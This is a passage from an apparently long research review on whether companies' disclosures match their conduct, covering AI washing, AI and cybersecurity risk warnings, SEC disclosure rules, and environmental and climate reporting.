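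A company in the ninth group for disclosure and the third for staff has a gap of +6, which indicates washing. If those positions were reversed, the gap would be −6, which indicates hushing. Lawsuits over AI washing were concentrated among companies with high scores, so the measure seems to pick up at least some real exaggeration. Companies whose competitors spent heavily on research also tended to have higher scores.

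The scale can't measure how common either practice is, because it only ranks companies against each other. If every company doubled its claims without hiring anyone, all the gaps would stay the same.

### Similar results from China

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, ran a similar test on about 2,300 Chinese companies from 2018 to mid-2025, leaving out finance and information technology. They used financial reports and the slides that companies show investors. An AI model that can read images gave each document an exaggeration score from 0 to 1. A chart with specific performance figures that matched the text scored near 0, and a stock picture beside grand claims scored near 1. They then calculated:

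AI rhetoric = density of AI keywords × (1 + exaggeration)

The measure of action combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data assets, and the share of its payroll that went to technical staff. It reflects technical investment in general as much as investment in AI.

The results resemble Li's. Companies with more rhetoric invested more over the following year, but a company that increased its own rhetoric did not then invest more. Among companies that had difficulty raising money, more rhetoric was followed by slightly less investment.

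| Study | Claims examined | Companies compared with one another | Each company compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | US earnings calls, without technology companies | More talk, more AI staff later | No link |
| Cao and colleagues | US 10-Ks, with technology companies | More AI staff, more disclosure the next year | Not tested |
| Wen and Guo | Chinese reports and slides, without technology companies | More rhetoric, more investment later | No link |

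Wen and Guo classify 12.4% of their observations as AI washing, meaning that a company's rhetoric was in the top 30% of its industry and its later investment was in the bottom half. If rhetoric and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations (30% × 50%) would meet this definition by chance, so the 12.4% figure does not by itself show widespread deception.

### How share prices respond to AI talk

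Companies have a financial reason to talk about AI. In Li's data, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk was associated with a share return about 0.25% higher over the three days around an earnings announcement. Having more AI staff made no clear difference to returns over those days, probably because investors cannot see hiring as it happens.

The benefit did not last for companies that talked about AI but had no AI staff in any of the next four quarters. For these companies, one standard deviation more AI talk was associated with a return about 1.2% lower after a year. Companies with more AI staff did much better, though the size of this effect is uncertain. One standard deviation more AI staff was associated with a one-year return 25% higher in the 2025 paper and 9.3% higher in the 2026 poster.

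Wen and Guo found a sharper reversal in China. More AI rhetoric was associated with a gain of about 1.2% around earnings announcements, but with a loss of about 7% over 180 days if the company's later investment was low.

Both studies classify a company as AI washing partly by what it did after making its claims, so investors could not have identified these companies at the time. Deteriorating business may also explain the fall in price. A company in trouble might have cancelled its AI plans, and its shares would have fallen whatever it had told investors.

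There is better evidence that executives talk up AI when they gain from a higher share price. Li compared companies whose chief executives' wealth depended heavily on the share price with companies where it depended little. After the release of ChatGPT, the first group increased its AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the second, with almost no difference in hiring. According to the Li poster, companies also talked much more about AI on calls in the week before a share sale, and the market's response was about seven times as large as at other times. Investors therefore have most reason to be suspicious of AI claims when a company is about to sell shares.

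### What a share price can show about a warning

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn and how uncertain they are about it. If the price moves when the company publishes a warning, and there is no other news, investors probably learned something new about its finances from the warning. If the price does not move, they may already have known about the risk or thought it too small to matter.

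Safety practice can easily have too small an effect on a company's value to matter to its share price. In an invented example, better testing cuts a $100 billion company's chance of a $500 million AI failure from 3% a year to 1%. That saves an average of $10 million a year, which might add 0.2% to the company's value when all future years are counted. Share prices often move by more than that in a day, so a researcher would struggle to detect the effect even if investors understood the testing perfectly. The 0.2% excludes any harm to other people that the company would not have to pay for.

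Risk factor disclosures in general do contain financial information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined 10-Ks from the first years after the SEC made the section compulsory. Companies that faced more risk disclosed more risk factors, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors' assessments of risk and value reflected the disclosures. However, a model of what investors would have expected explained about 80% of the variation in how much companies disclosed, so only a small part could have been news.

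Updated risk factors may be more informative than warnings that a company repeats every year. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors in a 10-Q had lower share returns around the filing date.

### AI warnings and option prices

Cao and colleagues tested AI warnings separately. Only 310 companies met their narrow definition in 2023. They compared these warnings with share prices and option prices the next year. A put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, works like insurance against a fall. Investors pay more for options when they expect bigger price movements, so researchers can work out expected volatility from option prices.

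Companies that warned about AI had higher expected volatility than similar companies that did not. The difference was about 40% of the sample average. Their share prices also had larger movements that the wider market did not explain.

The researchers conclude that these companies also had more tail risk, meaning a greater chance of a rare and very large fall, but the evidence is mixed. Insurance against large falls was relatively expensive for companies that warned, which supports the conclusion. The skewness results are evidence against it. Skewness is negative when option prices imply that very large falls are more likely than very large rises. The sample average was −0.44, and companies that warned were 0.04 closer to zero. Overall, the results are clearer evidence of larger movements in both directions than of a special danger of collapse.

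Cao and colleagues also found that investors paid a higher premium for protection against volatility in companies that warned about AI. But *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that this premium was smaller the more companies changed their risk factors in general, which suggests that new information made investors less uncertain. The results may differ because Cao and colleagues tested whether a company had an AI warning, not whether the warning was new.

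Expected volatility varied little with the subject of the warning. Warnings about competition were associated with slightly more of it than warnings about cybersecurity, and warnings about regulation and ethics were associated with the most. If the link came from poor safety practice, we would expect warnings about attacks to stand out from warnings about rivals with better AI. A more likely explanation is that companies that warn about AI tend to be in volatile businesses. The study's controls for industry and size would remove only part of that difference.

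### Smaller price falls after a disclosed risk

A 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

Investors may react less to an incident because they had already allowed for it, but this explains a large difference in reaction only if they had thought the incident quite likely. Suppose an incident would cost a company $1 billion. If investors thought it had a 10% chance of happening, the company's value would already be $100 million lower, so the incident would take off another $900 million. If they had thought the chance was only 1%, it would take off $990 million. The first drop is only about 9% smaller than the second.

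A company that warned of a risk may see a smaller fall in its share price after an incident because the warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue, which reduces the incident's cost to the company. Company size may also explain the smaller fall, since large companies warn more and a given loss is a smaller share of their value. Both explanations could hold even if the company neither prevented any harm nor limited the damage, so a smaller fall in share price doesn't show that the people harmed were any better off.

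### Financial risk and safety practice

Most of these studies measure whether companies build AI or whether investors consider them risky. A company that hired 100 engineers to release a chatbot quickly, and nobody to test it, would score well on Li's measure of action, and its AI claims would be true. It would also be more exposed to AI harm than before, so companies that make honest claims about AI investment could even have more incidents.

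*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists another type of washing that is closer to safety, "ethics/trust washing", such as when a company publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Comparing the company's claims with its hiring or patents would not reveal this gap, because it might still employ hundreds of AI specialists and have excellent patents.

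Researchers could adapt Li's method to look for this. They would count only statements about testing, monitoring and security, and compare them with the staff who do that work:

Safety walk = 100 × jobs in AI testing, monitoring and security / all AI-related jobs

Dividing by AI-related jobs instead of all jobs would partly account for exposure, because a company that builds more AI has more to test. The measure would work best for companies that develop and test their own systems.

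## Cybersecurity disclosures compared with breaches and security practice

Nobody seems to have tested whether companies that warn about AI have more AI incidents, but researchers have run the equivalent test for cybersecurity. Companies describe both risks in the same filings, lawyers review the text, and investors cannot inspect the systems. Cybersecurity has the longer record, because by the late 1990s some companies were writing about it and newspapers were reporting breaches. The SEC urged companies to disclose more about cybersecurity in 2011 and 2018 and required it in 2023, so researchers can see how the text changed each time.

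The comparison is imperfect. A breach usually needs an attacker, while a chatbot can give dangerous advice without one.

### Mitigation language and later breaches

Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, searched news reports from 1997 to 2008 and found 62 public companies that had a security breach. They collected the security warnings from the last annual report before each breach. For comparison, they chose 62 companies with no reported breach and took one annual report at random from each. Some reports contained no security warning and a few contained several, so the sample had 77 passages, 43 from breached companies and 34 from the others.

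Software grouped the passages into clusters by the words they contained. A decision tree, a program that learns simple if-then rules, then used the clusters to predict whether a company would suffer a breach. It split the passages into two groups, one that tended to contain verbs such as "prevent" and "implement" and another that consisted mainly of nouns for things that can go wrong, such as "disaster", "failure" and "interruption".

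| Wording | Passages followed by a breach | Passages not followed by a breach | Share followed by a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action terms | 7 | 20 | 26% |
| No action terms | 28 | 7 | 80% |

The tree classified 48 of these 62 passages correctly (77%), compared with 56% for always guessing "breach". The version Wang, Kannan and Ulmer published in 2013 reports the same accuracy and describes the safer group as text with "risk-mitigation themes". In other words, companies that described what they did about the risk had fewer breaches than companies that only warned of it.

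The 80% figure is high partly because the researchers chose a sample in which half the companies had been breached. The likelihood ratio is a better guide. In the sample, 80% of passages from breached companies lacked action terms, compared with 26% of passages from the others, a ratio of about 3. If 2% of all companies have a publicly reported breach each year, a warning without action terms would raise an investor's estimate of a company's breach risk to about 6%, and action terms would lower it to about 0.5%. That difference is useful, although about 94 of every 100 companies whose warnings lack action terms would still have no reported breach that year.

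The researchers chose the number of clusters that gave the fewest errors, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it would be on new filings. Counting words also cannot distinguish a commitment, such as "we have implemented controls to prevent attacks", from a warning, such as "we may be unable to prevent attacks".

Exposure could also explain part of the result. About 41% of the breached companies were in business services, a category that includes software and internet companies. The results were similar after the researchers accounted for industry, but they list no such check for company size, and large companies attract more hackers and more reporters. When they added the companies that had no security warning, the tree put them in the safer group. Those companies had shown no sign of care, so they probably had fewer breaches because they had less to steal. Some companies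 that used action terms may have had fewer breaches for the same reason.

Investors seem to have noticed the difference in wording only after a breach. When the annual report came out, share prices did not respond clearly to warnings with or without action terms. After a breach, share prices fell further if the company's warning had contained no action terms.

### Warnings after the 2011 guidance

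In guidance published in 2011, the SEC's staff took the view that companies' existing duties might require them to disclose cyber risks and incidents (Alston & Bird, 2018). The guidance was not binding, but cyber warnings became commonplace afterwards, according to Orrick's *SEC Commissioners Provide Guidance on Cybersecurity Disclosures After Wave of Record Incidents* (2018).

Li, No and Wang (2018) studied how well companies' cyber risk warnings predicted incidents before and after the 2011 guidance. According to the summary in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026), few companies mentioned cyber risk before 2011, and those that did usually faced a real threat, so their warnings helped predict later incidents. After 2011 many more companies warned of cyber risk, and the link between warnings and later breaches weakened. Attacks also became more frequent over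 the period, so the guidance may not explain the whole change.

This is what likelihood ratios would predict, and it is discouraging for AI. Cybersecurity warnings became less informative after the regulator encouraged all companies to write them, and AI warnings have become common even without such encouragement. If AI disclosures follow the same pattern, researchers looking for warnings that predict incidents should start with filings from before 2023, when companies did not yet include AI warnings routinely.

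Later filings can still be informative, because companies differ in how much they write and in the words they choose. Adams and Moore (2025) note in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* that Li, No and Wang also found that longer cybersecurity disclosures were associated with more incidents. Florackis and colleagues (2023) scored each company's cyber risk by measuring how closely the wording of its risk factors between 2007 and 2018 resembled that of companies that had suffered a major attack.

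They used two measures of resemblance. One was Jaccard similarity, applied to words instead of labels. The other, cosine similarity, also takes account of how often each word appears:

cosine similarity = sum over all words of (count in A × count in B) / (size of A × size of B)

Suppose a hacked company's text uses "breach" twice, "customer" once and "card" twice, while another company's uses "breach" once, "customer" twice and "outage" twice. The texts share two of their four distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.5. The size of a text is the square root of the sum of its squared word counts, which is 3 for both texts, so the cosine similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (3 × 3), or about 0.44.

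*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) found that the score predicted later cyberattacks. Shares in high-scoring companies also had higher expected returns, which the usual financial risk factors did not explain. Investors normally demand higher returns for riskier shares, so they seem to have recognised the risk of cyberattack.

This is the best evidence that the wording of a risk factor can predict harm, but the score probably measures a company's exposure to attack more than the care it takes with security. A retailer whose warnings resemble those of hacked retailers is likely to hold the same kind of customer data. A customer comparing how well two retailers protect card numbers would learn little from the score.

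### What ransomware victims had told investors

Adams and Moore started with 61 US public companies that suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They sorted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity from the companies' 10-Ks into four categories: future risks, efforts to reduce risk, responses to an incident, and damage.

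Before the attack, 94% of the companies had warned that a cyberattack could disrupt their business, but only 18% had mentioned ransomware. In the year before the attack, the median company made 11 statements about what could go wrong and one about what it was doing to prevent it. About 43% of the companies made no statements about prevention. For AI incidents, too, general warnings are far more common than specific ones.

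Companies that had described their safeguards before an attack seem to have done slightly better, but the evidence is weak. Four of those 30 companies (13%) later reported a dollar figure for their losses, compared with ten of the 31 that had not described safeguards (32%). A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight. Reporting a figure is also a poor measure of damage, because companies that claim on insurance are more likely to know what an attack cost them, and nine of the 14 companies that gave a figure mentioned insurance. Companies that had described safeguards were about as likely as the others to call the attack immaterial.

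The word "immaterial" is fairly uninformative about the size of a company's loss. Among the 14 companies that reported a loss, the median was $17.9 million for those that called the attack immaterial and $44.5 million for those that did not. With so few companies, that difference could easily be due to chance. As shares of revenue, the medians were 0.49% and 0.81%.

Every company in the sample had been attacked, so the study cannot show whether companies that describe their safeguards are less likely to be attacked. Wang and colleagues' small sample from before 2009 is still the more direct evidence on that question.

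### The 2023 cybersecurity rule

In 2023 the SEC moved from guidance to binding rules. A company must report a material cybersecurity incident under the new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Each year it must also describe, in the new Item 1C of its 10-K, how it identifies and manages cyber risks, how its board oversees them, and what role and expertise its managers have.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen use AT&T to show how the documents differ. In the risk factors of its February 2024 10-K, the company warned that cyberattacks "could have a material adverse effect" on its operations. In Item 1C of the same report, it described oversight by the board's audit committee and a security office with "a large team of highly trained security professionals". That April, an attacker copied records of customers' calls and texts from AT&T's workspace on another company's cloud platform. AT&T reported the theft on an 8-K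 in July. An investor who read Item 1C in February had no way to tell whether the security team had secured that workspace, though the theft does not prove that anything in Item 1C was false.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen also measured how far the rule changed what companies write. They sorted the cybersecurity sentences of 3,440 companies by topic.

| Topic of the sentence | Risk factors (Item 1A), 2024 | Item 1C, 2024 |
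|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | 76% | 13% |
| How the company manages risk | 16% | 43% |
| Board oversight | 1% | 20% |
| Managers' role | 1% | 13% |
| Other, including suppliers | 6% | 11% |

The median company had 26 cybersecurity sentences in its risk factors, one more than the year before, and added 29 in Item 1C, so companies did not just move old warnings to a new heading. The rule produced thousands of statements about present practice that someone with the right records could check.

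The 8-K requirement has produced much less. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had reported an incident under Item 1.05 by February 2025, and many of the early reports stated that the incident had not had a material impact. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found 54 reports from 36 companies by November 2025. That is roughly one company in 200, so these reports alone cover too few breaches for a good test of Item 1C.

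### Item 1C compared with measured practice

Haapamäki and Sihvonen counted the words in each Item 1C section, had a language model summarise it to see how much of the text was redundant, and counted specific details, such as names, dates and quantities, as a share of all words. The average section had 739 words, with about one such detail in every 20 words.

They then tested whether these features were related to the company's record. About 16% of the companies had previously disclosed a cyber incident, and 6% had reported a material weakness in their IT controls, meaning a flaw serious enough to allow a significant error in the accounts. Neither made a clear difference. Other things equal, companies with an earlier incident wrote about 1% more, or ten words, a difference well within the range of chance. Disclosures from companies with an IT weakness were about as long and as specific as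 the rest.

This is the nearest thing so far to a comparison of Item 1C with measured security practice. An investor could not have used the length or detail of the section to pick out companies with known problems. But the scores measured the form of the text, not whether it was true, and two sections of equal length may describe very different programmes. IT weaknesses of this kind also concern the systems used to produce the accounts, which are only part of what hackers attack.

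*Cybersecurity Show-and-Tell* (Varghese, Tosyali and Hansen, 2025) examined content and did find a link between past breaches and some of the themes companies wrote about. The two results are compatible, since a breached company might write the usual 700 words but devote more of them to the area where it failed. Varghese and colleagues interpret the themes as a signal to investors of stronger security, but the link does not establish whether the companies had become more secure.

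When companies could choose what to disclose, a past breach was one of the best predictors of how much they wrote. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the mandate removed this difference between breached companies and others by making them all describe the same things. Larger and more profitable companies wrote more, and so did companies whose closest competitors wrote more. Companies whose 10-Ks contained more legal language wrote shorter and less specific sections, which fits the theory that fear of lawsuits discourages precise commitments. More favourably for the rule, companies with a board committee for risk wrote more specific text, so the section reflects at least one real feature of governance.

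Companies may also keep disclosures vague because details could help attackers. The four industry experts whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed gave this as one reason for generic text, along with fear of litigation. They thought the rule mainly helped companies internally, by making them document who was responsible for security. If so, the rule could improve practice even though investors learn little from the disclosures.

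Many companies add credibility to their disclosures by naming an outside standard. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview* found that 60% of the S&P 100 companies it surveyed did this in Item 1C, and 51 companies named the framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. But a company can truthfully write that the framework "informs" its programme after adopting only the easy parts, without passing an audit against it.

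No published study appears to have compared Item 1C with outside security ratings or with the number of security staff, though both comparisons look feasible. Adams and Moore describe earlier work in which researchers scanned organisations' networks for misconfigured systems and malicious traffic, then used the results to predict which organisations would report an incident. Someone could run similar scans on companies that claim in Item 1C to monitor their systems continuously. Comparing staffing would be even simpler, because the résumé data that Li used for AI jobs presumably covers security jobs too. Internal records would be better evidence than either, but they rarely become public except through litigation such as the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds.

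Investors showed little reaction to the new section, Item 1C. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined share prices and trading volumes over the three days around 1,204 of the filings and found that neither was related to the section's length, redundancy or detail.

### When investors reward security claims

Voluntary claims about security spending seem to have had more effect. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, Havakhor, Rahman and Zhang (2026) studied 1,933 public companies from 2006 to 2018 and found that lenders and shareholders accepted a lower return for financing companies after those companies disclosed investments in cybersecurity.

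Secure companies might disclose more and also borrow more cheaply, so simply comparing disclosure with borrowing costs would not show whether disclosure itself lowers those costs. The researchers therefore used comment letters, in which SEC staff ask a company to improve its filings. A company that starts describing its security spending after such a letter does so partly because the SEC wrote to it, not only because it has good news. This reduces the problem, but a company that receives a letter may also improve other parts of its filing, and investors may be responding to those changes.

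The benefit was larger for companies that had invested more in cybersecurity. It was also larger when the text was less generic and when more analysts followed the company. Havakhor and colleagues argue that a brief mention in a 10-K prompts analysts to investigate, and that the company gains most if they find real spending behind it. On this account, a commitment is informative when outsiders can investigate it and are willing to do so. However, spending is only an input to security, and the study measures how investors viewed the companies, not how often they were breached.

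### Proposals for an AI version of the rules

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose extending the SEC's approach to cybersecurity disclosure to AI. They want a new 8-K item for material AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, a long outage, or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. They also want a standing AI section in the 10-K, where companies would explain how they test and monitor their systems and respond to failures, who is accountable, and which suppliers they rely on. In the meantime, they want the SEC to publish AI guidance similar to the 2011 cybersecurity guidance.

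To show the need for this, they collected 7,856 8-Ks that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results, and they rarely mentioned risks or safeguards. Of the filings a language model could read, it rated two thirds as positive in tone. Companies filed most of the 8-Ks under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all category, so they were largely choosing which AI news to tell investors. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together filed only 56 of the 8-Ks.

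Strauss and colleagues believe that the cybersecurity rule has worked, because companies now report incidents faster and more comparably and appear to spend more on security. The evidence on Item 1C supports only part of this. The rule got companies to write about their practices, but nobody has shown that investors can use the text to tell good security from bad. Their interim proposal carries a particular risk, because the 2011 guidance seems to have originally diluted cyber warnings.

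A new 8-K item would also reveal little about harm to people other than investors, because companies would have to report an incident only if it was material to investors. It might add little information about costly failures either, since Zillow and General Motors disclosed theirs without it.

The case for a 10-K section is stronger. If every company had to answer the same questions, investors would no longer have to guess what silence about AI testing meant, and researchers could compare the answers with incidents. The section would be more useful if it required facts that someone could check, such as how many systems an outside team tested that year, instead of a description of the process. The main objections to the cybersecurity rule would also apply. Business groups warned that the rule would be expensive, help attackers, and lead companies to design their policies around the form.

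SEC chairman Atkins, by contrast, opposed AI-specific disclosure rules in December 2025. Strauss and colleagues report his general view that materiality should decide what companies disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues confirm that the SEC still relied on this general test in late 2026. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would let most companies drop risk factors from their annual reports. The cybersecurity requirements were still in the federal rulebook in June 2026, under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*. US public companies therefore have to tell investors who oversees their cybersecurity, but they do not have to say who tests their AI.

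## Environmental and workplace-safety reporting compared with conduct

Pollution and workplace injuries are easier to study than cyberattacks or AI incidents, because American companies have had to report them to the government for decades. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that factories release each year. Earlier US environmental laws had not used publicity in this way to reduce pollution, according to *Evidence on the pernicious effect of financial report environmental disclosure* (Freedman and Patten, 2004). Factories estimate the figures themselves, but they must report them whether or not the company discusses pollution in its annual report. Researchers can therefore compare what a company tells investors with a measure of its conduct that the company did not choose.

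### Do cleaner companies disclose more?

The unravelling argument predicts that clean companies will disclose more about pollution than heavy polluters, because they have good news to report. Legitimacy theory predicts that heavy polluters will disclose more, because they have reputations to repair. Each theory has support from a well-known study.

*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Patten, 2002) compared the toxic releases of 131 US companies, adjusted for size, with the environmental discussion in their annual reports, and found that worse polluters disclosed more. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) found instead that cleaner companies disclosed more.

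| | Patten | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 131, from a wide range of industries | 191, from the five most polluting US industries |
| Text | Annual reports, which include some required disclosures | Only what companies chose to publish, such as environmental reports |
| What raised a company's score | More discussion of the environment | Mainly figures and other details that are hard to fake |
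| Result | Worse polluters disclosed more | Cleaner companies disclosed more |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. In Clarkson and colleagues' index, up to 79 of the 95 points are for hard disclosure, which a poor performer cannot easily imitate, such as emissions data or an outside check of the report. The other 16 are for soft disclosure, such as a statement of the company's environmental vision. Any company can write that it is committed to clean rivers, but to write "we released 310 tonnes of solvent, against 420 last year and a target of 300" it has to have the figures, and it would rather not publish them if they are bad.

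A high score on this index therefore mostly means that a company published a lot of data. By contrast, much of the environmental discussion in an annual report concerns fines, clean-up costs and new regulations, so a heavy polluter has more to write about even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Exposure probably explains some of the rest, since an oil refiner causes more pollution than a software company and also writes more about it. Patten adjusted for size and industry, but companies in the same broad industry can handle very different amounts of toxic material. Clarkson and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the cleaner industries.

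However, Clarkson and colleagues also found patterns that only legitimacy theory could explain. Companies whose environmental reputation was under threat tended to make soft claims. A reader who judged companies by page count could easily have mistaken such a company for an environmental leader.

The choice of performance measure also matters. A critical review of those measures, also titled *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, examines inconsistent measurement as a likely reason for the contradictory results. Suppose a factory recycles 50% of its 100 tonnes of waste one year and 60% of 200 tonnes the next. Its recycling rate improves, but its releases rise from 50 tonnes to 80. Similarly, an AI developer's filters could block a larger share of attacks while more attacks get through, if the total number of attacks rises fast enough.

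British pay data allow an unusually clean test of voluntary disclosure because large employers have had to publish their gender pay gaps since 2017. Huang and Lu (2021) used these compulsory figures to check what companies had disclosed voluntarily in 2015. The companies with the smallest gaps had disclosed the least. Agencies that rate social performance also gave higher scores to companies with larger gaps. If a law ever forces AI developers to publish standard test results, researchers could check today's voluntary statements in the same way.

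### Vague climate commitments and emissions

Hand-scoring reports is slow, so later researchers trained language models to do it. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, used one to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports that large companies in developed countries published from 2010 to 2020. The model also judged whether each commitment was precise. Their measure is roughly:

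cheap talk = imprecise climate commitments / all climate commitments

If a report contains 20 commitments, and only five give an amount and a date, its score is 0.75.

Bingler and colleagues found that companies with more "cheap talk", meaning vague climate commitments, had higher emissions and more damage to their reputations. So, at least for climate, the vagueness of a commitment is informative. It is weaker evidence about how hard a company is trying to cut emissions, because a steelmaker may find precise targets harder to set than a bank does and would emit more in any case.

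Joining a voluntary reporting scheme did not make companies' disclosures more precise. In an earlier paper, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold examined companies that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, whose recommendations were then the best-known voluntary standard. They concluded that the companies' support was mostly cheap talk, and that the companies chose to report mainly climate information that was not material. There was less cheap talk among companies that investors had jointly pressed for change. This resembles the finding that lenders and shareholders rewarded cybersecurity claims more when analysts were following the company closely.

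The same method would work on AI commitments if there were a standard measure of each company's AI harm, as tonnes of carbon dioxide are for emissions. Jaworski and Sutton's ratings already provide the other half of the comparison by separating substantive passages from boilerplate.

### Companies that proclaimed their social responsibility

In August 2019, 181 companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a group of American chief executives, on the purpose of a corporation. It listed customers, employees, suppliers and communities alongside shareholders, and the signatories promised to "deliver value to all of them". In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) tested whether the signatories broke fewer laws than other companies. Signing required little commitment, and the paper cites research showing that almost none of the chief executives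 asked their boards for approval first.

The test used Violation Tracker, a database of federal penalties above $5,000 compiled by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. It covered 141 listed signatories and 3,961 other companies. The signatories were unusually large, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal gave more weight to the other companies that resembled them, until the two groups matched in market value, profitability, debt and several other respects.

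The signatories had a worse record than their peers. The table shows the share of companies penalised in a year, using 2018 and 2020 data. The gaps between the two groups come from the study, but each group's rate is a rough estimate based on those gaps and the overall rates.

| Type of violation | Signatories | Weighted peers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any federal violation | about 65% | about 44% | 21.2 |
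| Labour, including workplace safety | about 45% | about 31% | 14.3 |
| Environmental | about 25% | about 14% | 10.8 |

Part of the gap could arise because companies with more sites have more chances to be penalised. If every site had a 1% chance of a penalty each year, a company with 50 sites would have a 39% chance of at least one, and an equally careful company with 100 sites would have a 63% chance. Matching companies on value and similar measures corrects for this only roughly.

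The signatories' record did not improve relative to their peers' after they signed. This result is harder to attribute to the number of sites each company has, since few companies double that number in two years. The pandemic makes 2020 an unusual year to judge them by, but the result was the same when the researchers compared 2017–18 with 2020–21.

The signatories did as well as or better than other companies on some measures. They were no more likely than their peers to pay large settlements over wages or discrimination, or to face SEC sanctions. They were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But their legal record gave no reason to trust a company more because it had signed.

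Rating agencies nevertheless gave the signatories better environmental and social scores than their peers. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) had already found that such scores rise with the amount a company voluntarily discloses, and are unrelated to its compliance record or carbon emissions. An investor who used the scores to check a company's claims was therefore relying largely on the company's own disclosures.

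Some evidence points the other way. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a 2021 paper by Chava, Du and Malakar, which found that companies discussing the environment more on earnings calls later released fewer toxic chemicals. One explanation Raghunandan and Rajgopal offer is that executives often raise these subjects because an analyst has asked, which leaves less opportunity for greenwashing. The two papers also measured different things, since a company can cut its toxic releases and still be fined for underpaying its workers.

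### What happens to dated targets

A target to cut emissions by a stated amount by a stated year is more precise than a statement of purpose, and anyone can check it when the year arrives. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (9%) had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31%) had disappeared.

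Finnair, Finland's national airline, is one of the 320. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its financial statements did not mention the 2020 target when 2020 came. By then the airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The success rate is uncertain because some targets disappeared. If the other 633 companies all met their targets, the success rate is 88% among companies with a known outcome. Among all companies that set a target, it could be anywhere from 61%, if every vanished target was missed, to 92%, if every one was met. The lower end is more plausible because companies have little reason to stop mentioning a target they have met. Some of the successes may also owe more to the pandemic, which cut travel and production in 2020, than to the companies'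 efforts.

Companies faced almost no consequences for missing their emissions targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that journalists tended to rely on companies' own disclosures of their results. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in failed companies' share prices, press coverage, environmental scores or shareholder proposals. But companies' press coverage and environmental scores had improved significantly when they first announced the targets. In Spence's terms, the target was a poor signal because a company that expected to miss it could announce it as easily as one that expected to meet it.

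Current climate targets do not look like a reliable guide to conduct either. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Among those with a target for direct emissions, from sources such as their own boilers and vehicles, 58% reported flat or rising direct emissions since 2021. The corresponding shares were 40% for emissions from purchased electricity and 62% for emissions by suppliers and customers.

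These figures do not show that the targets had no effect, because there is no comparable figure for companies without targets. A growing company might have emitted even more without a target. The Russell 3000 is a broader group in which only 34% of companies have targets, but comparing it with the S&P 500 does not help either. Its median direct emissions fell by 41% while those of the S&P 500 were flat. However, the median could have fallen because smaller companies with low emissions started to report.

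Even numerical disclosures can give the wrong impression. Reporting rules let companies calculate their electricity emissions either from the power grids they use or from the contracts and renewable energy certificates they buy. Nvidia and T-Mobile both reported zero electricity emissions for 2025 by the second method, but substantial emissions by the first. Outside assurance would not resolve this, because it covers whether a company has calculated its figures properly. Tonello notes that a company with assured data can still be off track.

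The AI boom is one reason climate targets are at risk. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, and Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34%. In a Conference Board poll of sustainability executives, 55% chose cost or competing demands for capital as something that might lead their companies to change or delay a climate target. Safety commitments compete with the same AI expansion for money and staff, so there is little reason to think they are better protected than climate targets.

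### The mine-safety experiment

The studies discussed so far test whether investors can predict a company's conduct from its disclosures. Governments often also require disclosure in order to change that conduct. A rule can achieve either aim without the other, and the best evidence of this comes from American mines.

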